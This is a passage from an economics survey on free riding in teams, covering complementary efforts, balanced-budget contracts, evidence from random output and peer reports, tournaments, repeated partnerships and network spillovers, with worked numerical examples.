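Now let member i's effort cost be cᵢa²/2. The surplus at a common effort a is a − (c₁ + c₂)a²/2, so the efficient effort is 1/(c₁ + c₂). A member with a share αᵢ is willing to match the colleague up to an effort of αᵢ/cᵢ. Both are willing to reach the efficient effort only if

α₁ = c₁/(c₁ + c₂) and α₂ = c₂/(c₁ + c₂).

If c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, the efficient effort is 1/4 and the shares must be 25% and 75%. With an equal split, member 2 would stop at 1/6, and the team would reach 89% of the maximum surplus.

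When the weakest link determines output, the member who finds work harder gets the larger share, because an extra percentage point helps only if it goes to the person holding the others back. If the same members' efforts add up instead, the best shares are the other way round, with 75% for the member who finds work easier, because that member responds more strongly to a larger share. Ray, Baland and Dagnelie (2007), in *Inequality and Inefficiency in Joint Projects*, credit Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1983 that the case for concentrating rewards on one person depends on efforts being substitutes.

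### Coordination replaces free riding

The weakest-link team has many other equilibria. If member 2 chooses 0.3, member 1 cannot raise output above 0.3 and does best to choose 0.3 too. Every common effort from 0 to 1/2 is an equilibrium for the same reason. Ray and colleagues note that perfect complementarity produces this continuum of equilibria with different surpluses, and they analyze the best one.

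Both members prefer 1/2 to any lower common effort, but each must trust the other to choose it. The table shows one member's payoff under equal shares when each chooses between 1/2 and 1/4.

| Own effort | Colleague's effort is 1/2 | Colleague's effort is 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

The low effort is safe, while the high effort is worthwhile only if the colleague matches it. A member should choose the high effort only if the colleague is more than 75% likely to do the same. In larger teams, the member needs to be 75% sure that every colleague will choose the high effort. With nine colleagues who decide independently, each must be about 97% likely to choose it.

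Talking is more useful here than in the additive team. A member who promises to choose 1/2, and is believed, has an incentive to keep the promise. A member who intends to choose 1/4 gains nothing by persuading the colleague to work harder, because output will be 1/4 either way.

No contract that bases pay only on output can remove the worst equilibrium, in which neither member works. If one member does nothing, output is zero whatever the other does, so the other member gains nothing by working. This is true even if an outsider can add or take away money.

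### Strong complementarity is not enough

Most tasks are less strict than weakest-link production. If the crew loading the baggage is slow, the crew fuelling the plane may be able to help or make up some of the time. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite when efforts simply add up and zero when only the weakest link counts. A standard family of technologies covers the range between them:

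y = n × [(a₁^ρ + … + aₙ^ρ)/n]^(1/ρ), with an elasticity of 1/(1 − ρ).

The scaling makes output equal to n × a when everyone chooses effort a. Each member's marginal product at equal efforts is then 1 for every elasticity above zero. The efficient effort is 1 for everyone, as in the additive team, and the maximum surplus is n/2.

Under equal shares, a member receives 1/n of that marginal product and works until the marginal cost is also 1/n. Each member's effort is therefore 1/n in the only equilibrium in which everyone works, however strongly the efforts complement one another. A pair reaches 75% of the best surplus and a team of ten reaches 19%, the same percentages as when efforts are additive. The members can sustain an effort of 1 only when the elasticity is exactly zero, where production has a kink.

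Galashin and Popov (2016), in *Teamwork Efficiency and Company Size*, derive this relationship for a much broader class of smooth technologies in which the members are interchangeable. For any technology in this class, the marginal reward under equal shares is 1/n of the reward needed for efficient effort. Complementarity affects the size of both rewards but not their ratio.

The temptation to shirk does shrink, however. The table gives a member's best response under equal shares when the colleague chooses the efficient effort of 1. A member who also chooses 1 gets a payoff of 0.5.

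| Elasticity of substitution | Best response to an effort of 1 | Gain from choosing it | Equilibrium effort of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (additive) | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.095 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.079 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.036 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.006 | 0.5 |
| 0 (weakest link) | 1 | 0 | Any common effort up to 1 |

At an elasticity of 0.01, shirking raises a member's payoff by only about 1%. People who ignore such small gains might keep working at the efficient level. The predicted equilibrium effort is still 0.5, because if one member drops to 0.97, the other does better by dropping slightly further, and so on until both reach 0.5.

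Small errors in the members' work can have the same effect. Suppose that, in the weakest-link pair with this scaling, output is twice the smaller contribution, and each contribution independently falls up to 0.01 above or below the member's effort. At equal efforts, each member has only a 50% chance of being the weakest link. An extra unit of effort then adds one unit to average output, and the member who supplied it receives half of that. Both members therefore choose an effort of 0.5, which is now the only equilibrium. The errors remove the coordination problem but bring back free riding, although the gain from shirking at the efficient efforts is again small, at about 0.003.

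### Rising effort can still be inefficient

Some economists have argued that complementarity can overcome the free-rider problem in large teams. According to Galashin and Popov, Christopher Adams showed in 2006 that effort need not fall as a team grows if its members' efforts are complementary enough. This does not conflict with the result above, because in his setting a new member can also make everyone else more productive.

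In an example that Galashin and Popov adapt from Matthew McGinty's work, output is not divided by the number of members inside the brackets:

y = (a₁^ρ + … + aₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ).

With an effort cost of a²/2, effort under equal shares rises with team size if the elasticity is between 1 and 2. If ρ = 0.4, a person working alone chooses an effort of 1, each member of a team of four chooses 2, and each member of a team of nine chooses 3. But the efficient effort per member rises faster, from 8 in the team of four to 27 in the team of nine. So although its members work harder, the team of nine reaches only 21% of its maximum surplus, compared with 44% for the team of four.

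Adams made a similar argument in his 2002 paper, replying to Eugene Kandel and Edward Lazear's claim that effort falls as partners join a firm. He pointed out that this is clear only if one partner's effort does not affect another's productivity. That may be true of doctors who share a building, but a careless worker on a production line makes the workers further down less productive.

His formal example supports the argument less well. Output is the product of all the efforts, each raised to a power α, and he concludes that effort rises with team size n once α is above 2/n. But by his formula, if α is 0.9, effort falls from about 5.6 to 2.5 when a fourth member joins a team of three. Neither team has an efficient level of effort to compare these figures with, because output eventually grows faster than the cost of effort, so the surplus has no maximum.

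### Complementarity and equal shares

Complementarity affects which division of output keeps the loss smallest, though it does not remove the loss. Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a joint project may do best if one member has most of the stake in it. Ray and colleagues ask how far this holds when efforts are imperfect substitutes. They consider identical members, a constant cost per unit of effort, and output that grows less than proportionally with effort.

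If the elasticity of substitution is two or lower, equal shares give the largest surplus, and any move from unequal towards equal shares raises it. Above two, equal shares are no longer best for at least some team sizes. In simulations, the best division often gives equal shares to a few members and nothing to the rest. Giving everything to one person is best only at elasticities of about three or higher, and the exact threshold depends on how quickly the returns to effort diminish.

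Equal sharing becomes more attractive if each further unit of effort costs more than the last, because it spreads the work. For the quadratic costs in the examples above, Ray and colleagues' formula implies that equal shares are best at every elasticity, so the 75% that a pair reaches is the most it could reach under any fixed percentages. They also extend the case for fixed percentages to teams whose output is multiplied by a random factor, provided the members are risk-neutral.

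Their main examples are joint projects in which each person's share depends on the property they own. A farmer who owns more land along an irrigation channel benefits more from maintaining it, but the channel works only if the other farmers also clear their sections. They cite several studies of irrigation in developing countries that found less maintenance overall where landholdings or farm incomes were more unequal, even though the larger farmers worked harder. That fits a technology with strong complementarity, though unequal villages may also differ in other ways that make cooperation harder.

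### O-ring production

In Rauh's (2018) *The O-ring Theory of the Firm*, workers divide a set of tasks among themselves, and output is zero if anyone shirks or makes a serious mistake. He concludes that there is no free-rider problem, because a shirker cannot benefit from the others' work. The name comes from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer and refers to the faulty seal that led to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

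Legros's test supports this conclusion for a balanced team without luck. If each member can only work or shirk, and one shirker reduces output to zero, then zero is the only other output a member can cause. Shirking costs nothing, so the team passes whenever the project is worth doing, because it can give each member a share that covers the cost of his or her work. If the product sometimes fails even when everyone works, the same shares still work for risk-neutral members if they cover those costs on average.

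The result is less favourable for an employer whose workers dislike risk. In Rauh's main example, with one of the constants set at 3, a team of n succeeds with a probability of 1/(3n) even if everyone works, so a worker alone succeeds one time in three and a team of ten one time in thirty. If the employer can see only the team's output, each worker in the larger team needs a bonus a hundred times as large, and average pay per worker is ten times as high. Incentives become expensive because workers who did their jobs lose their pay so often, not because anyone can free ride.

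Free riding also returns if workers can choose how careful to be. Suppose two workers each make a part, and effort a is the probability that the part works. The product sells for 0.8 if both parts work and is worthless otherwise, and each worker's effort cost is a³/3. The efficient effort is 0.8, but with equal shares both workers choose 0.4. The team then earns only half the maximum surplus, a smaller fraction than the additive pair earns. When one worker makes less effort, the other's part is less likely to be useful, so the other works less too. No other balanced contract gets both to choose the efficient effort, since nobody can tell from a failed product who was careless.

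### A few fixed levels of effort

A finite choice of efforts usually makes efficiency possible, but not always. The additive pair just passes Legros's test if its members can choose only 0 or 1. If they can also choose 1/2, either of them could cause an output of 1.5, and the test gives 1.5 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 1.25. This is more than 1, so the pair fails the test and full efficiency is impossible.

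Legros's two partners, who can each either work at a cost of 1 or shirk at no cost, can fail for the same reason. If they produce 2.5 when both work, the efficient surplus is 0.5, but either could shirk and reduce output to 1, which is more than that surplus. They would pass only if they produced at least 3 when both worked.

Now suppose output is 1.001 when only partner 1 works, but still 1 when only partner 2 works. An output of 1 then proves that partner 1 shirked, and an output of 1.001 proves that partner 2 did. The contract can give all the output to the one who worked. If both work, each receives 1.25, for a payoff of 0.25. A partner who shirks alone gets nothing, so the efficient efforts are now an equilibrium without large fines.

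Legros uses tiny changes of this kind to prove that solvable partnerships are "dense" among those with a given finite number of efforts, meaning that every partnership that fails the test has one arbitrarily close to it that passes. The result is correct but fragile. The contract in the example depends on a difference of 0.001 in output, so rounding output to two decimal places would make full efficiency impossible again.

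More levels of effort make the necessary differences smaller. Suppose the members of the additive pair can adjust their efforts in steps of 0.1, and member 2 is 0.1% more productive than member 1. If each unit of output is worth a million dollars, a one-step cut by member 1 reduces output to $1,901,000, while the same cut by member 2 reduces it to $1,900,900. A court would have to tell from a $100 difference in the accounts who shirked. Luck that moved output by even a few hundred dollars would weaken that evidence, and the contract would need very large payments to deter shirking.

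In some teams, the structure itself also produces matching deviations. Legros notes that if the members are interchangeable in production and cost, each can always mimic the others. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, who study random output, warn that conditions which hold in almost all finite cases leave out ["many meaningful cases"]. One of their examples is a public subscription, in which people contribute money towards something they will all use, and a missing dollar has the same effect on the total whoever withheld it.

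## Can better information about efforts restore efficiency?

A team can divide its output efficiently if a court can verify something that differs depending on who shirked. When output depends partly on luck, it can provide this evidence if some results are less likely when one particular member shirks. A second measure of output, a colleague's report, or the order in which people work can also provide evidence.

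### Luck that affects members differently

Maskin (2001), in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, compares two examples in which each of two members can either work, at a cost of 3, or shirk at no cost. In one, output is 12 with probability 2/3 if both members work, 1/3 if one does, and 0 if neither does; otherwise it is 0. Efficiency requires both to work. Each member's work raises the probability of an output of 12 by 1/3, so each must receive at least 9 more when output is 12 than when it is 0. Together they must receive at least 18 more, but output is only 12 higher.

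In the other example, output can also be 8. It is never 8 if member 1 shirks and never 12 if member 2 shirks. The contract can therefore give member 1 the whole output when it is 8 and member 2 the whole output when it is 12. Both members then work, and the budget balances at every output.

The evidence need not be conclusive. Suppose work costs 1.5 and the probabilities are as follows:

| Who works | Output 12 | Output 8 | Output 0 | Average output |
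|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 8 |
| Only member 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 | 6 |
| Only member 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 6 |
| Neither | 1/6 | 1/4 | 7/12 | 4 |

Both members should work, since each adds 2 to average output at a cost of 1.5. Under equal shares, each would get only 1 of that 2 and would shirk. But an output of 8 is half as likely if member 1 shirks, and an output of 12 is half as likely if member 2 does. The members can therefore add two payments to the equal split. Member 2 pays 2 to member 1 when output is 8, and member 1 pays 3 to member 2 when output is 12.

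Working raises member 1's chance of receiving the payment of 2 by 1/4 and member 2's chance of receiving the payment of 3 by 1/6, so each gains 0.5 on average. This brings each member's reward for working to 1.5, just enough to cover the cost, and slightly larger payments would make both strictly prefer to work. When both work, the two payments cancel out on average. Neither member ever owes more than his or her share of the output. Both bear some risk, however, so the scheme suits people who care only about their average pay.

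### Conditions for telling members apart

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet credit Williams and Radner (1988), in *Efficiency in Partnership When The Joint Output is Uncertain*, with first demonstrating that random output can make a partnership efficient. The exact condition that Legros and Matsushima found compares the members' temptation to shirk with the evidence their shirking would leave. Let each member deviate alone, perhaps by shirking only some of the time, and let pᵢ(x) be the resulting probability of output x when member i deviates. The members can be efficient if and only if the ratio

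total gain from the deviations ÷ (n × [1 − Σₓ minᵢ pᵢ(x)])

has a finite ceiling. The gains are those the members would make before any extra payments. The sum in the brackets takes the smallest of the members' probabilities for each output and adds these up. If all the deviations lead to the same probabilities, the sum is 1 and the denominator is zero.

In the table's example, the ratio never exceeds 2.5 under equal shares. In Maskin's example with two outputs, the ratio has no upper bound, because both members can gain from shirking while changing the probabilities in almost the same way. Legros and Matsushima also show that if members can lose only so much, only the average limit on losses affects whether efficiency is possible, so a rich partner can make up for a poor one.

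#### Pairwise identifiability

A condition used by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, depends only on the probabilities and not on anyone's costs. For member i, list the probabilities of each output under every action i could take while the others behave as agreed. Call this table Πᵢ, and let Πᵢⱼ be the table formed by placing member j's list below it. The two members are pairwise identifiable if

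rank Πᵢⱼ = rank Πᵢ + rank Πⱼ − 1.

The rank is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The formula subtracts 1 because both lists include the row for agreed behaviour. If the condition holds, no deviation by i, even a random one, changes the probabilities in the same way as a deviation by j. In the three-output example, each member's list has rank 2 and the combined table has rank 3, so the condition holds. With only two outputs, no table can have a rank above 2, so the condition fails.

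#### How many outputs are enough

The same reasoning shows how many different outputs a team needs. With |X| possible outputs, probabilities can change in only |X| − 1 independent ways, because they must add up to 1. Member i has |Aᵢ| possible actions, and so |Aᵢ| − 1 ways to depart from the agreed one. For i's departures to be independent of j's, the team needs

|X| ≥ |Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ| − 1.

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove that if this inequality holds for at least one pair of members, efficiency is possible for all but exceptional probabilities. Two members who can each only work or shirk need three outputs. If they each have eleven levels of effort, they need 21. A firm that measures its profit to the nearest dollar easily has that many, so a shortage of outputs is rarely the main obstacle.

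#### Compatibility

Efficiency doesn't require every pair of members to be distinguishable. A weaker condition, compatibility, fails only if there is a change in the probabilities that every member could cause alone. In symbols, choose weights λᵢ(aᵢ) of zero or more for each member's possible deviations, and suppose that

Σ λᵢ(aᵢ) × [p(x | a\*) − p(x | aᵢ, a\*₋ᵢ)]

is the same for every member at every output x. Here a\* is the agreed list of actions, and a\*₋ᵢ is the same list without member i. Compatibility requires this common value to be zero.

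Suppose a law firm has two partners in each of two cities and keeps separate accounts for each office. A shortfall in one office does not show which of its partners shirked, but it clears both partners in the other. The firm can pay those two whatever the first office forfeits, and vice versa. But this gives each office a reason to bribe someone in the other to shirk, which is the same conflict of interest that an outsider has.

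Compatibility still allows some shirking to go undetected, but not shirking that would undermine the efficient actions. If a member could save effort without changing the probabilities, the saving would raise the team's surplus, so the original actions would not have been efficient. A team that wants to enforce other actions needs stronger evidence. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet mention a team whose most profitable behaviour harms the surrounding community. They give a stronger condition under which payments between members can make every deviation costly, and the team can scale these payments up until they outweigh any gain from deviating.

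### From a balanced average to a balanced budget

Compatibility is enough because a team can build its contract in two steps. The first gives each member the whole output minus a fixed fee, as in the earlier contract with an outsider, so nobody gains by deviating from the efficient actions. In the table's example, average output is 8, so a fee of 4 per member makes total pay equal output on average.

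The budget still doesn't balance at every output. An outsider must add 4 when output is 12 and collects 8 when it is 0. These payments cancel out on average because an output of 12 is twice as likely as an output of 0. This step needs no evidence about who shirked.

In the second step, the members take over the outsider's role without changing their own incentives. When member 1 works, an output of 0 becomes less likely and an output of 8 more likely, so an adjustment that is the same at both outputs leaves member 1's incentive unchanged. For member 2, the adjustment must be the same at outputs of 0 and 12.

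| Output | Pay to each after the first step | Adjustment for member 1 | Adjustment for member 2 | Final pay of members 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | −8 | +4 | 0 and 12 |
| 8 | 4 | +4 | −4 | 8 and 0 |
| 0 | −4 | +4 | +4 | 0 and 0 |

The result is Maskin's contract. If there were only two outputs, both members' work would make the high output more likely. Giving either member any of the outsider's gain from failure would then weaken someone's incentive to work.

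### When only total effort matters

Extra outputs don't help if their probabilities depend only on the sum of the members' efforts, as in the public subscription, no matter how many levels of profit the accounts distinguish. Edward Green and Robert Porter's model of price-fixing has the same problem. Firms secretly agree to limit production and can observe only the market price. Because the price depends on total production and luck, a fall in price doesn't reveal who broke the agreement.

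Deliberate shirking can again bring such a team close to efficiency. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet show that this is possible if two conditions hold. First, some pattern of random behaviour, such as one member's occasional idleness, makes at least one pair of members distinguishable. Second, for each member, there is a pattern under which no combination of that member's actions imitates another. A team with only two possible outputs still has too little evidence to benefit.

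### Several measures of output

Battaglini's *Joint Production in Teams* shows that a team needs more output measures than its total number of effort choices divided by n − 1. This condition has a geometric explanation. Suppose each member chooses a single effort and the firm measures fees and client satisfaction. As one member's effort varies while the others' efforts stay efficient, the two measures trace a curve on a graph. All the members' curves pass through the point that efficient efforts produce. Problems for the contract arise only at other points where all the curves meet, because every member can reach those points alone.

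Two curves on a flat graph can easily cross a second time, and a small change in one of them usually moves the crossing without removing it. A team of two therefore needs a third measure to keep its members' curves apart. Two measures are enough for a team of three, because three curves rarely share a second crossing. Each measure adds a dimension in which the members' curves can miss one another, but each additional choice of effort turns a member's curve into a surface that covers more of the graph.

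Some two-member teams can reach efficiency with only two measures. If fees equal a₁ + a₂ and the satisfaction score equals a₁ + 2a₂, a shortfall of 5 in both measures points to member 1, while shortfalls of 5 and 10 point to member 2. The curves here are straight lines, so they cannot cross twice. When a team meets the general condition, its contract can also limit members' losses. Under a further weak condition, Battaglini finds that the efficient outcome is the only equilibrium without random choices that also withstands secret agreements among members.

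### A colleague who reports

Miller's scheme uses one member's knowledge of another's effort. Take the additive team of three, whose efficient output is 3. Member 1 sees member 2's effort but not member 3's, and reports "good" or "bad" before anyone knows the output. One version of the contract pays:

| Report and output | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
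| Good, 2.9 | 0.29 | 2.61 | 0 |
| Bad, 2.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Bad, 3 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.7 |

If output falls short, member 1 gets a tenth of it after a good report but a fixed 0.3 after a bad one, and so does better to report "bad" after seeing member 2 shirk. Member 2 would then get nothing, and so prefers to work. If output falls short after a good report, only member 3 can be responsible, and member 2 can receive member 3's forfeited pay. Member 1 also has a reason to work, since shirking would cut member 1's pay from 1.3 to 0.3 and save at most 0.5 in effort cost.

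Pay is never negative, so the members need no savings. But member 1 earns only 0.01 by reporting honestly when output is 2.9, so member 2 could shirk and buy a good report from member 1 for 0.02. When everybody has worked, member 3 could also pay member 1 for a false bad report, which would cost member 1 nothing and raise member 3's pay from 1 to 1.7. Miller acknowledges that secret payments can break the scheme.

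He also assumes that the observer sees a colleague's effort without having to work at it. If watching takes time, the observer may neglect it. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) designs a contract that gives a monitor a reason to do the job properly even when observation is private and takes effort.

### Ranking the members

A team may be unable to measure anyone's effort but still have some idea of who worked hardest. Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer, in *Efficient Tournaments within Teams*, show that a court-verifiable ranking can be enough even if it is often wrong. In the additive pair, suppose member 1 comes first with probability

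a₁ʳ/(a₁ʳ + a₂ʳ),

where a higher r makes the ranking more accurate. At the efficient efforts, working slightly harder raises a member's chance of coming first at a rate of r/4. Under equal shares, an extra unit of effort costs a member 1 and earns only 1/2, so the prize for coming first has to supply the other 1/2. The winner's share of output must therefore be (1 + r)/(2r).

| r | Chance of coming first after working 10% harder | Winner's share | Loser's share |
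|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 150% | −50% |
| 1 | 52% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 55% | 75% | 25% |
| 5 | 62% | 60% | 40% |

When r is 1, the winner receives the whole output. A member who supplies 40% of the effort has a 40% chance of winning, so each member's average pay equals his or her own contribution. The lottery gives members, on average, what a court could give them directly if it could verify their efforts.

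A less accurate ranking requires the loser to pay the winner, which limited liability may rule out. If the ranking is very accurate, with r above 5 in this example, the loser's share is large enough that a member can do better by accepting second place and working much less.

With ten members and r = 2, the winner receives 55% and everyone else 5%. Holmström's remark that competition has no value in itself still holds, because the ranking helps only as evidence of effort. In *On the optimality of competition within a team*, Aytimur (2021) studies a two-member team whose employer sees such a ranking and finds that the best contract always uses it.

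Gershkov and colleagues suggest that firms could base rankings on questionnaires completed by peers, subordinates and superiors. Their model takes the quality of the ranking as given, but partners who rate one another have a reason to mark their rivals down. Gershkov and colleagues also suggest that their result may explain why partners often have the same specialism, since a firm can compare two tax lawyers more easily than a tax lawyer and an architect.

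#### When one member knows more

A doctor leading a medical team may know better than the nurses how much the team's effort will help a patient. She could exaggerate the benefit to make the nurses work harder, or slack off and blame the patient's condition. *How to share it out* (Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer, 2015) adapts the ranking contract to deal with both temptations.

Suppose output is k(a₁ + a₂), only member 1 knows k, and r is 1. If member 1 announces k′, the winner receives 2k′² and the loser receives the remaining output, even if it is negative. Both members then choose an effort of k′, whether or not the announcement is true. Each expects half the output and bears the same effort cost, so member 1 does best by maximizing the surplus, which requires announcing the true k. If k is 1, announcing it truthfully gives member 1 an average payoff of 0.5, while announcing 1.5 gives 0.375.

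The method also works when several interchangeable members have private information. But if members affect production differently, it can generally align the incentives of only one informed member.

### Working in sequence

Members who work one after another can use the final output to report on one another. In *Efficiency in sequential partnerships*, Strausz (1999) finds a balanced rule for such teams that makes efficient production the only equilibrium outcome, without formal reports or unlimited fines.

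The additive pair shows how output can serve as a report. Member 1 works first, and member 2 sees the result before choosing an effort. The contract pays:

| Output | Member 1 receives | Member 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | y − 1 | 1 |
| At least 1 but less than 2 | y | 0 |
| Less than 1 | y − 1 | 1 |

If member 1 supplies an effort of 1, output cannot fall below 1, and member 2 must raise it to 2 to be paid. That effort costs member 2 half a unit and earns 1. If member 1 supplies only 0.99, member 2 can supply no effort, leave output at 0.99, and still receive 1. Member 1 then loses 0.01 on top of the cost of the effort, whereas supplying 1 would have given a payoff of 0.5.

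Member 2 can't make a false accusation, because output can fall below 1 only if member 1 shirks. Renegotiation doesn't make shirking worthwhile for member 1 either. If member 1 chose an effort of 0.99, the pair could then agree that member 2 should work after all, which would create a further gain of about 0.5. Even if member 1 received all of that gain, member 1's pay would be only about 0.49, compared with 1 for full effort.

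This arrangement suits tasks with a natural order, such as drafting a contract and then checking it, but would be less useful for two lawyers arguing a case together. Strausz finds in *Moral Hazard in Sequential Teams* that his rule still works when members see earlier efforts imperfectly. But according to Gershkov and colleagues, the rule would encourage a member with private information about productivity to exaggerate.

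### Who sees whom

Seeing a colleague's work can also affect effort under ordinary profit sharing, because a member who sees shirking may shirk too. Whether being able to see each other's work helps depends on how the members' efforts combine.

Suppose three people can each either work, at a cost of 1, or shirk. Their project earns 5 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.1 if one person works, 0.3 if two do, and 0.8 if all three do. These efforts are complements, since each additional worker makes the next one more useful. All three should work, and the team can divide only the 5 it earns from success. The table gives the smallest payments after success that will persuade everyone to work.

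| Who sees whom before choosing | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees anybody | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Members 2 and 3 both see member 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 | 5.25 |
| Member 2 sees member 1, and member 3 sees member 2 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 2 | 4.68 |

Only the chain in the last row is affordable. If member 1 shirks, member 2 sees this and shirks too, and member 3 then does the same. Shirking by member 1 would therefore lower the chance of success from 0.8 to zero, so a payment of 1.25 is enough. When members 2 and 3 both watch member 1 but not each other, member 2 cannot influence member 3 and needs a larger payment than in the chain.

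Now suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which makes the efforts substitutes. The third worker adds only 0.1 to the chance of success, so each member must be paid 10 after a success. A member who sees a colleague shirk has more reason to work, because their own effort now adds 0.2. Shirkers don't have to fear that colleagues will shirk too, so the required total is 30 regardless of who observes whom.

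### Working together repeatedly

Partners who expect to work together for years can punish a shortfall by cooperating less in future. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) shows that this may not be enough to restore efficiency, even when the partners are very patient.

In their example, a project succeeds with probability a₁ + a₂, up to a maximum of 1. Success is worth 1 to each partner, and effort costs qa². The partners see whether the project succeeds but not each other's effort. The following figures are for q = 2.8:

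| | Effort of each | Chance of success | Average payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, acting selfishly | 0.18 | 36% | 0.268 |
| Best repeated equilibrium | 0.5 | 100% | 0.300 |
| Efficient efforts | 0.36 | 71% | 0.357 |

At the efficient efforts, the project fails 29% of the time even though both partners have worked as agreed. A selfish partner counts only half the benefit of extra effort, so each failure must reduce that partner's future payoffs by an amount worth 1. Since nobody knows who was responsible, both must suffer the loss. This lowers each partner's average payoff by 0.29 per round, to 0.07, which is less than they would get without cooperating. More patient partners can spread each punishment over more rounds, but the total loss doesn't shrink.

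In the best repeated equilibrium, the partners work harder than is efficient. Each exerts effort of 0.5, which makes success certain, so a failure means that somebody shirked. They can threaten to stop cooperating forever after a failure and never have to carry out the threat. The partners must be patient enough to sustain this equilibrium, but more patience can't raise the payoff above 0.3. Only partners who give the distant future the same weight as the present can reach full efficiency.

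The result is different if output indicates whose effort was probably missing, because the team can then reward one partner at the other's expense instead of punishing both. In the three-output example, an output of 8 could earn member 1 better terms in later rounds, and an output of 12 could do the same for member 2. Fudenberg and colleagues show that sufficiently patient players can get arbitrarily close to efficient payoffs if no deviation by one player has the same effect on output probabilities as a deviation by another. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet extend this result, known as a folk theorem, to the weaker condition of compatibility.

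Repetition can thus replace side payments in money, but it still requires evidence about efforts. For the same reason, a long relationship between an employer and a single worker is easier to manage than a partnership. Only the worker's effort is hidden, so the employer can raise the worker's future pay after a success and cut it after a failure, and either change is simply a transfer between the two.

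### Peer pressure

A shirker can suffer guilt or colleagues' disapproval without the team losing any money, so these penalties are compatible with a balanced budget. As Gershkov and colleagues recount, Kandel and Lazear showed in 1992 that peer pressure, in which they included guilt, social norms and mutual monitoring, can weaken free riding even when members receive constant shares of output. Unlike disapproval, guilt can affect a member even if nobody notices the shirking.

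Suppose each member of the additive team feels g units of guilt or embarrassment for every unit of effort below the efficient level. An extra unit of effort then brings 1/n in pay and avoids g in guilt, so each member chooses an effort of 1/n + g, up to the efficient level of 1. Reaching that level requires g to be at least 1/2 in a team of two and at least 0.9 in a team of ten.

Weak pressure may raise output much more than it benefits the members. If g is 0.1, each member of a pair works 20% harder than without pressure, but still falls short of full effort and feels bad about it. After subtracting this discomfort, the average payoff rises only from 0.375 to 0.38. If the pressure is strong enough to produce full effort, nobody feels this discomfort, and the payoff is 0.5.

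Applying peer pressure can itself create a free-rider problem. In a team of ten, persuading one colleague to supply another unit of effort raises everybody's pay by 0.1. If the awkwardness of speaking up is as bad as losing 0.2 in pay, no member gains by doing it, although the colleague's nine teammates would together gain 0.9 in pay.

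## Do spillovers along a network repair the free-rider problem or worsen it?

In most of the examples so far, a member's effort either had no effect on colleagues' productivity or affected them all alike. Real teams are less uniform. A litigator may get much more done when the firm's researcher works hard but gain nothing from the tax specialist's efforts. Economists describe this pattern as a network, a table of weights G in which Gᵢⱼ measures how strongly the efforts of members i and j interact. If one person's hard work encourages others to work harder, a well-connected team might seem able to overcome free riding.

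### Output when pairs of efforts interact

Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2023), in *Equity Pay in Networked Teams*, use a formula that adds one term for each pair of members to the additive team:

y = Σ aᵢ + (β/2) Σ Gᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ, with an effort cost of a²/2 for each member.

The first sum is what the members would produce without interaction. The second runs over all pairs and counts each pair twice, so it is multiplied by 1/2. Members have no links to themselves. The number β sets the strength of the interactions. The paper studies complements, for which β is positive, but the formula also describes substitutes if β is negative. In the paper's main version, the total raises a project's chance of success. Here it is an amount of money, and there is no randomness.

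The weights are the same in both directions. This is no real restriction, because the two members of each pair share a single term. If an hour of research makes an hour of litigation more productive, an hour of litigation must make an hour of research more productive by the same amount.

Member i's marginal product is 1 + β Σⱼ Gᵢⱼaⱼ, so it depends on how hard the linked colleagues work. With a share αᵢ of output, the member works until the marginal cost, aᵢ, equals that share of the marginal product:

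aᵢ = αᵢ(1 + β Σⱼ Gᵢⱼaⱼ).

A larger share therefore has two effects. It increases the reward for the member's own work, and it makes the member respond more strongly to colleagues, as Dasaratha and colleagues point out. Solving the equations for all members together gives

a = (I − βAG)⁻¹α,

where α is the list of shares, A is a table with those shares on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the same kind of table with ones on its diagonal. The efficient efforts solve the same equations with every share equal to 1.

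### How encouragement travels

Suppose three members form a line, with member 2 in the middle and each link of weight 1. Let β be 0.5 and the shares be equal.

| | Members 1 and 3 | Member 2 | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.41 | 0.47 | 1.21 |
| Efficient efforts | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If member 1 supplied one more unit of effort, member 2's marginal product would rise by 1/2. Member 2 keeps a third of that, and so would supply 1/6 of a unit more effort. In response, member 3, who never deals with member 1, would supply 1/36 of a unit more. Under the efficient plan, these increases would be 1/2 and 1/4 of a unit.

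Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) showed in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted* that when each player's best effort rises linearly with the efforts of others, equilibrium effort is proportional to Bonacich centrality. This measure, from sociology, counts all the paths that start from a person, including those that double back, and gives longer paths less weight. Each step along a path multiplies its weight by β/n in a team with equal shares, but by β under the efficient plan. Sharing therefore weakens the encouragement passed along at each step, as well as the original incentive to work.

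This also explains why free riding narrows the differences in effort between members. Member 2 should work a third harder than the other two but works only a seventh harder, because most of the reason for the extra effort is its effect on colleagues.

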